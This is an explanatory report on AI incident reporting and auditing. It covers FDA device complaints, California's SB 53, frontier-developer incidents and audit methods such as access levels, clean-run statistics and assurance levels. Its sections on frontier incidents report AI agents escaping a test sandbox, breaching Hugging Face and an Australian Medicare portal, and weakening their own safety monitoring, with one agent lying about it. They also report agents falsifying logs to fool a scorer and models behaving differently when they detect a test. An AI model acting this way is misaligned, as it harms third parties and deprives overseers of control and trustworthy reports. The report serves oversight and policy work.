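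Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, said the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

Complaints about TruDi rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but the reports cannot show that the system became more dangerous. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate of complaints per operation would have hardly changed. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident. Even if the rate did rise, the cause could have been the new software, some other change to the product, or less experienced surgeons.

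Integra is right that a single report proves little. But the lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the reporting system does not collect the facts that would settle the question. An investigator would want the number of operations performed with each version of the software, and a record of where the screen showed the instrument and where it actually was. With both, the investigator could rerun the disputed operations on the old version. The rise in complaints is a good reason to ask for those records.

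### Proposed repairs

The easiest improvement would be a better reporting form. Reporters choose from a long list of problem codes, but the codes are too general to identify AI errors. In openFDA, the agency's public data service, reports received from April to August 2026 include 156,996 uses of a code for incorrect or imprecise results and 11,850 uses of one for software problems. In another 15,295 reports, no suitable code was available. A bleed missed by an AI device would probably be coded as an incorrect result, along with faulty glucose readings.

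A few AI-specific fields would help: the software version, whether the AI function was on, what equipment supplied the data, and what the user did with the result. These fields would have answered some of the questions about TruDi. Babic and colleagues also want the database to track mistakes by technicians and analysts, and they want serious injuries and deaths to be independently investigated before anyone files a report. Waiting for an investigation could delay the warning by months, so an early report with a later correction, as in the European Commission's draft form, would work better.

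None of these fields would reveal a drop from 90% to 80%. To detect such changes, Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on any significant change in the training data or conditions of use, and check how the device performed for different groups and for pairs of similar patients. But patients and equipment can change without the manufacturer's knowledge, as Babic and colleagues acknowledge. In the brain-scan example, the hospitals changed the scanner settings, so the manufacturer might have had nothing to report.

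Continuous monitoring would deal with this more directly. Hospitals would compare the program's results with the final diagnoses in patients' records and send the totals to the manufacturer or the FDA. This is feasible for brain bleeds, which doctors usually confirm within days. Monitoring is much slower for a cancer that appears two years after a clear scan, and for rare diseases. If each of 20 hospitals saw one case a year, it would take ten years to collect the 200 cases in the table. Someone would also have to pay for the work, and each hospital gains little from finding a fault that shows up only in pooled data.

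Labels could prevent some failures. Babic and colleagues support something like a nutrition label, which would list the kinds of patients on whom the manufacturer trained and tested the device. Hospitals often cannot find out whether their patients resemble those patients. Of the 691 devices cleared by July 2023, 660 had public summaries that gave no demographic information about the test patients.

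### What the FDA has done so far

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform for reports on all the products it regulates. It combines seven older databases, and the agency planned to add MAUDE's reports in May, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters*. In July the FDA's website still named MAUDE as the database for device reports. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that the platform does not change what companies must submit. Reports should be easier to search, but some may still omit the event's location.

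In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which included questions about how to monitor them after sale. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health-care providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. The agency has also made AI one of its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. None of these steps yet requires manufacturers to report how accurate their devices are in use.

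The FDA has fewer experts for this work than it did. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main testing unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and that the unit that writes policy on AI devices lost about a third of its 30 staff. The health department replied that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

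The first monitoring of AI devices in hospitals may come from outside the FDA. In November 2026, the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI said it would work with the agency to track how these devices perform in use and was looking for hospitals to help develop a method (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). Its head, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.

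## Incident reporting by frontier AI developers

California keeps the incident reports it receives from frontier AI developers confidential, whereas the FDA publishes the reports it receives on medical devices. The state's law, SB 53, has required developers to report some incidents since 1 January 2026. Nearly a year later, nobody outside the state government seems to know whether any developer has filed a report. In that time, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, entered a restricted part of an Australian government website and weakened OpenAI's own safety monitoring, but SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to report any of this.

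### The California portal

Developers file reports with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a secure online portal. Members of the public can also use the portal, according to the office's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

A report can be very short. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the form to cover the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer can complete the form without giving the model's version, the day it noticed the problem or the names of anyone it has warned. It may, but need not, amend the report if it learns more later.

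The office must review every report from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The office or the attorney general may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, so journalists and rival developers cannot obtain them that way.

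Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large frontier developers must also send the office a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state could learn from these summaries that an unreleased model behaves dangerously. But Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a duty tied to risk assessments gives companies a reason to skip the assessments or do them badly, unless the law sets a minimum standard. The maximum civil penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

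From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be hard to preserve with so few developers. If the report mentioned one cyberattack by an unreleased model, most readers would guess whose model it was. Other developers would learn little from the report if the office removed enough detail to prevent that.

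Neither the California office nor the EU's AI Office seems to have published how many reports it has received from frontier developers. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A count of zero could mean either that no incident had qualified or that companies were ignoring the law.

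### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in, and when

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. Agents got around the isolation, exchanged messages with one another and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while trying to pass the tests. An unreleased research model did most of this, and the public model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

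The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | How |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unplanned message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Its own observation |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders linked unusual network activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop | Monitoring software |
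| 5 July | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service, and took it offline | An alert after the service failed |
| 16 July | The public learned that an AI agent had breached Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face | Its investigation of a new alert |
| 21 July | The public learned that the agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI |

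The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after discovering the takeover of the internal service. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also found that the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

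An outside authority might have understood the takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July, but only if it had received a report quickly. If California had required a report on the takeover, its 15-day limit would have expired on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. A 72-hour limit, like New York's from 2027, would have expired on 8 July, three days before the break-in began. Even then, the emergency office would have had little time and no obvious power to stop the tests.

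### The Medicare portal and the monitoring cases

An OpenAI research model entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal in Australia on 18 June. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare payments, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

An OpenAI model was researching public health-care costs when it accessed Australia's Medicare portal, much of which is open to anyone. OpenAI said the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Australian government agreed there was no evidence of access to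 patients' records.

Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Albanese complained publicly about the delay on 24 September. The government had known for two weeks by then, and emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays in Canberra too.

On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Hugging Face could detect an intruder in its own systems, but nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed these two cases.

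### Would SB 53 have required a report?

The table applies SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident to the events, with the clause on deception divided into its separate conditions.

| Condition | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Monitoring cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model's weights, or their theft, that leads to death or injury | No | No | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Control lost, but nobody hurt | Control arguably lost, but nobody hurt | Control arguably lost, but nobody hurt |
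| A catastrophic risk that materialises | No | No | No |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | Arguably | No known deception | Arguably, for the agent that lied |
| Not in a test designed to provoke that deception | Probably met | Probably met | Probably met |
| Materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed | Probably not | Unclear |
| Reportable? | Arguable, but a state official said no | No | Arguable in one case |

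Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The exclusion for evaluations in California's AI law covers only tests designed to provoke the deception itself, so the break-in is not exempt merely because it began in an evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes such evaluations as expressly excluded. But OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that the break-in arguably falls outside the exclusion.

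When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August reports contained evidence that they had. Agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and some succeeded on a small scale. They were mainly trying to fool the software that scored the test, so OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. That argument is weak where the agents altered records that a human investigator would also read.

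Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. The break-in injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. However, OpenAI's own report describes the agents' hacking abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape". Snow's answer was reasonable on 10 August, but it looks weaker after what OpenAI and its outside investigators published on 26 August.

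OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, three weeks before the main evidence of deception came out. The timing illustrates Arnold and Llerena's objection that a developer often cannot know whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk until it has investigated, even though a report is supposed to prompt that investigation.

In August, OpenAI proposed extending SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposed trigger is conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in, and probably the Medicare breach if internal file names count as confidential. It would omit the monitoring cases, and probably the 5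 July takeover of OpenAI's internal service, which was the best warning anyone had, because no third party was involved.

Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. There would then be a good case for reporting all the events in the table and the warnings in May, June and early July. This broad trigger would be manageable because the reports are so short. If ten developers each had 80 incidents a year, the office would receive 800 reports, compared with the two million medical device reports that the FDA gets.

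### What OpenAI's published cases added

OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework on 16 September, starting with six cases. The cases, all from training or evaluation, included attempts to hide mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* in Hürriyet Daily News. The framework also covers attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. It covers all of these even if nobody is injured, so it is broader than SB 53 in the area where SB 53 is weakest.

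By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of these as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Even under a legal duty to report, a company this slow to find its worst incidents would report them late, because the deadline starts only at discovery. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues.

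The published cases gave outsiders their first detailed view of a kind of failure that SB 53 mostly doesn't cover. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and others became public in other ways. Reuters, for example, linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had gained access to outside systems without permission. Other developers may have had no such incidents, or may not have disclosed them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI systems, has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's own investigation.

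### METR's investigation

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

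The investigators had unusually good access to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR took no payment, but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth of them.

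Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had disguised at least one action in roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, which made those records partly false.

OpenAI's report describes agents trying to find or steal the answers to a test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The motive affects the remedy, because keeping the answers off the internet would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer.

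The investigation largely excluded OpenAI's conduct. The investigators were to examine events from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May. They did not assess how OpenAI investigated the incident or its planned changes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organisational failures. OpenAI's own report fills in part of the timeline, but Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication and did not check its claims.

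OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although a private version of the report had included more than 100. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

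In a footnote to the report, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced their judgement while drafting and editing. They stand by their findings, but an investigator who needs the company's goodwill for future investigations has a reason to be gentle.

### California's suit against OpenAI

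California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. The state sued on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

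If those numbers are right, OpenAI had published at most a third of the incidents it knew about. The rest may have been minor, but outsiders cannot check. Even the total came out only because an official with subpoena powers investigated.

California accuses OpenAI of ignoring warnings, testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its safety practices. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

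California is relying on its Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law, which apply to businesses generally. It is asking the court to end the alleged practices, order the return of money wrongly obtained, and penalize each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, though it could count violations differently. Orders to end the practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

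OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). METR's findings support OpenAI's claim that other companies have similar incidents, but this does not answer the allegation that OpenAI withheld information from investigators, which a court has yet to decide.

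### Confidential reports or public ones

The suit illustrates the main argument for confidentiality. OpenAI had published more than two dozen incidents, and the state then used the number it had not published against it. A competitor's lawyers could conclude that it is safer to publish nothing. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, under a voluntary system, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Confidentiality also protects against copycats. When OpenAI found a flaw in another company's software in early July, it reported the flaw privately so that attackers would not learn of it before there was a fix.

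But confidentiality also keeps information from people who could use it. SB 53's list of people who may receive a report does not include the victim of an attack, other AI developers or foreign governments. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach only to California, the reporting rules would not have required anyone to tell the Australian government.

In July, Hugging Face publicly announced its breach before it knew who was responsible. This helped because OpenAI's staff already knew of an incident that might match when OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials four days later. Outside experts then publicly asked how secure the sandbox had been, what instructions the agents had received and how quickly OpenAI had noticed. The four items on California's form do not cover these questions.

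The events of 2026 do not show whether confidentiality makes companies more candid. No reports made through the confidential channel are publicly known, while OpenAI has published at least 27 incidents. However, the law did not clearly require a report on any of the best-known incidents. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident is also not strong evidence for voluntary disclosure, because the victim had already disclosed it.

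Setting different legal rules for different recipients of incident reports would remove much of the conflict. The law could require a developer to warn an affected organisation within a day or two of discovering an attack, and to send the emergency office a full confidential report that regulators could not use as the basis for a fine. Once the affected organisation had fixed the flaw, the developer would publish a summary under its own name. To discourage concealment, the law would penalise late, false or missing reports. Under these rules, Services Australia would have heard about the breach within days of OpenAI discovering it, and other developers could have learned from it without seeing the details of the portal's security.

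## How a technical audit is carried out

A technical audit can find a fault before it hurts anyone, without waiting for the developer to notice and report an incident. This works only if the auditor runs the right tests and the developer gives the auditor enough access.

### The steps, applied to the triage program

An audit needs a claim that could be false, such as "the triage program puts at least 95% of patients who need immediate care in its top group." The auditor should write down this criterion and the test method before seeing any results, because someone who has already found 93% may be tempted to call that close enough. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering test plans in advance for this reason. They also want auditors to apply outside standards as well as the company's own claims, since a company that claims very little could easily pass a check of those claims alone.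 There is not yet an agreed, detailed set of criteria for frontier AI.

The auditor and the company then agree on which versions, hospitals and kinds of harm the audit will cover. Auditors should be free to widen this scope if they find something unexpected, such as a problem with the monitors, and the report should list what they left out and why.

Next, the auditor asks for access to the program, past patient records, logs and staff. The company may refuse some requests for good reasons, such as protecting patients' privacy. If it refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as standards for financial auditors already allow.

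Before collecting evidence and running the tests, the auditor checks that the version under test is the one hospitals use. The auditor then reports whether the program met each criterion, with what confidence, and under which assumptions. The company can correct factual errors in a draft, and the final record should include its objections. The company's board receives the full report, while outsiders may get only a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

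If the program fails, the company corrects it and the auditor tests it again. The second test should use cases the company has not seen, because engineers who know which patients the program ranked wrongly could fix only those cases.

How often to repeat an audit depends on how fast its subject changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking a company's management once or twice a year, reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing behaviour automatically. For the triage company, that could mean an annual look at how it handles complaints, a full retest of every new version, and a daily count of empty readings.

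### Documents, systems and organisations

Suppose the triage company states in its test report that the program handles missing readings correctly. An auditor who only reads documents can check whether the report is complete and agrees with the company's other records. An auditor who deletes an oxygen value and runs the program will find that the statement is false. By interviewing the engineers, an auditor may also learn that one of them raised the problem months ago, but a manager postponed the repair to keep a launch date. The company could fix the software based on the test alone, but only from the interviews would it learn that it needs to change how it approves releases.

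An auditor can find weaknesses in a developer's claims by checking documents, which takes few resources and does not require running a model. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026), the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the survey's sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence.

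An auditor can assess a system correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen, and most have an equivalent in the triage case. An auditor might test the version for adults when the riskier product is one for children. A hospital might change a setting after the test, such as how many patients fit in the top group. Parts that work properly alone might be dangerous together, as the new monitors and the program were. Finally, a developer may protect its public service well but guard the model's weights poorly, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had tested.

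To avoid these errors, auditors have to examine the organisation as well. They can rerun a sample of the company's tests to see whether it reported them fairly. They can also pick one release, such as version 2.3 of the triage program, and ask for proof of every approval the company's rules required. For a frontier developer, they would want to know how it divides its computing hardware between projects, since a large undocumented training run could produce a model that nobody has assessed.

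### What each kind of access allows

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to see more than a model's inputs and outputs. An auditor with only this black-box access has to guess which inputs will make the model fail. White-box access to the model's internal workings lets the auditor calculate how a small change to an input would alter the output, and use the results to search for failures. The auditor can also train a copy of the model a little further. If this quickly brings back a dangerous ability, the developer's safety training had only hidden it. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to information about how a developer built and uses a model, to help them decide where to look.

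Brundage and colleagues use the same four categories of access as Casper and colleagues, including gray-box access, which gives a partial view of a model's inner workings. The table shows how all four apply to the triage program.

| Access | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | The program ranks some very sick patients too low |
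| Gray-box | Some intermediate steps, such as probabilities or a reasoning trace | An empty oxygen field becomes 98% before the program calculates the score |
| White-box | The model's weights, structure and all its internal calculations | Which readings affect the score most, and which small changes would push a patient down the list |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, documents and staff | The training records include few older women without chest pain, and nobody tested the new monitors |

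Later work has mostly refined this argument. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it lets auditors test the system itself and not just read a description of it. Auditors can also use the same tests on systems with different designs, and the company puts less of its confidential information at risk. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is not enough, since the paper defends it only as a minimum. Black-box tests are good at proving that a fault exists, but they often cannot reveal its cause or how many similar faults remain.

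White-box access also has limits, because an auditor cannot read a large model's billions of numerical weights as an engineer reads source code. For the empty-field error, the ordinary code that prepares the readings would be far more useful than the weights.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing and mostly involved an unreleased model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies throughout development.

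Auditors also need to talk to company staff who can explain the material under review. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo considers a million documents as useless as none if the auditor cannot talk to the people who wrote them.

In January 2026, most outside testers of frontier models still had only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues. Even this access was unreliable, because some developers limited how many questions testers could send, updated models during a test, or switched to a weaker model at busy times without telling anyone. Testers may therefore not know which model produced their results.

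Developers have reason to be careful, because a leak of the weights or training methods could help competitors and criminals. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and devices. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that lets an auditor run tests without copying the model and keeps the company from seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but Brundage and colleagues knew only of trials on small systems that were not in public use.

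### How much a clean test run proves

One repeatable failure proves that a fault exists, but it takes many more tests to support the claim that failures are rare.

Suppose the triage program fails on a fraction *p* of cases. The probability that it handles *n* independent, randomly chosen cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who sees no failures can ask how high *p* could be before such a run became very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a 5% chance, the auditor solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the solution is very close to 3/*n*.

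To support a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on a program's failure rate, the auditor needs 2,995 trials without a failure. With only 300 such trials, the bound is 1 in 100, and a program that fails once in 1,000 cases on average would pass all 300 trials 74% of the time. The 95% means that a program with a failure rate above the bound would pass every trial less than 5% of the time, not that the program has a 95% chance of being safe enough.

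In the triage case, the auditor could define a grave error as placing a patient who needs immediate care in the bottom half of the queue. Each trial would be the record of a past patient who turned out to need such care. If these patients make up 2% of emergency visits, the auditor needs the following records:

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on grave errors | Emergency visits needed |
|---|---|---|
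| 60 | 1 in 20 | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 150,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,500,000 |

A hospital with 50,000 emergency visits a year would take three years to supply the 150,000 records, and three such hospitals could supply them in one year. The auditor would need far more records to support the same claim about a smaller group. If women over 65 make up 15% of the urgent patients, the 3,000 trials include only 450 of them, and the bound for that group is about 1 in 150. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 would take a million visits.

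Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 might be too high. If 300 hospitals of this size used the program, they would see 300,000 urgent patients a year, and about 300 of those would end up in the bottom half of the queue.

The rule also assumes that no trial fails. If one does, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the auditor needs about 4,740 trials to support the same claim. The auditor should set the number of trials beforehand, because someone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually approve some bad programs.

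A clean run is also the wrong test for the looser criterion that the program should put at least 95% of urgent patients in the top group. Sixty clean trials would support the claim that a program meets this criterion, but a program that puts 97% of them in the top group would pass all 60 only about one time in six. The auditor should instead use a larger sample and allow some misses.

### Why a clean run can still mislead

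The 3/*n* bound applies only to cases like those in the test. If all 3,000 records came from hospitals with old monitors, none would have an empty oxygen field. Suppose that, at a hospital with new monitors, 2% of urgent patients have an empty field and the program puts half of those in the bottom half of the queue. The grave error rate from this fault alone would be 1 in 100, ten times the auditor's bound, although the auditor's arithmetic was correct. Old records can also leave out the patients who matter most, such as people who gave up waiting and went home before anyone diagnosed them.

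The trials must also be independent. An auditor could produce 3,000 cases by making 100 slightly different copies of each of 30 patients. But if the program treats all the copies of a patient alike, the auditor effectively has only 30 trials and a bound of about 1 in 10.

The bound applies only to the version and settings that the auditor tested, so an update can make it obsolete. Rerunning 3,000 stored cases on a new version of the triage program would be easy. Keeping the cases secret is harder, but necessary, because a company that has seen them can adjust its program to pass. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep auditors' test questions or train on them. They also suggest adding marked data to the tests so that auditors can detect whether a model was trained on them.

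Updates to frontier models are harder to track. A developer can change a model's standing instructions, safety filters or available tools without changing the model itself, and any of these changes may alter how it behaves. A hospital that builds a triage tool on a general-purpose model might not know about the change.

Some models also behave differently when somebody tests them. In August 2026 the AI lab Transluce reported an experiment in which it gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length with people who appeared to work at AI labs, as Krywko reports. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning traces that they recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said newer models no longer did so, which makes the problem harder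 to detect.

A model could make an audit's results misleading even if it recognises only some of the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 ordinary uses, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would then misbehave in 1 of every 2,000 tests, and would have about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. In that case, the auditor would report an upper bound on the failure rate that is ten times lower than the real rate in ordinary use.

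*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes black-box results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. That is reasonable for a program like the triage system, which makes one calculation and cannot detect an audit, but it is too optimistic for the models that Transluce tested.

Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Steinhardt objected that sampling ordinary conversations does not let anyone anticipate new problems. An auditor can test a model before release and then check whether its behaviour in real use matches the results. A large difference would be a reason to stop relying on the earlier tests.

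### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence a frontier AI audit can support.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What they cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions, reasoning traces, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
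| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions and past incidents, interviews across the company | Careless safety work; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
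| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden systems | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware |

The most important difference between the levels is how far the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements. An auditor who had trusted Cruise's written crash reports would not have learned that the car dragged a pedestrian. At AAL-2, auditors collect evidence themselves but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. They look for serious deception only at the top two levels, and AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough to verify compliance with a treaty between rival countries.

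Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. "Leading", they suggest, could for example mean any company that had a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if research on both received enough money soon.

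They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. A frontier developer could easily afford any of these. The shortage of qualified auditors and of secure ways to share information is a bigger obstacle than the price.

METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. For the review, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. People in some other industries would not call this an audit, because so much depends on what the company chooses to share.

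The levels describe how much work goes into an audit, but nobody seems to have measured how many more faults an AAL-2 audit finds than an AAL-1 audit. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in a system and its records, then having separate teams audit it at each level. Until someone does, the levels are useful for describing what an auditor examined but are weaker evidence of how often the auditor is right.

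### Using incident logs in an audit

Incident logs help auditors choose tests. After the woman's death in the triage case, an auditor of any similar product should test for more than an empty oxygen field. The monitors supply three readings (pulse, blood pressure and blood oxygen), and each could be missing, stuck at an old value or in the wrong unit. That makes nine faults, or 1,800 test cases if the auditor applies each one to 200 patients. The auditor should keep these cases separate from the random sample used to estimate the failure rate, since they are much harder than the cases on an ordinary night.

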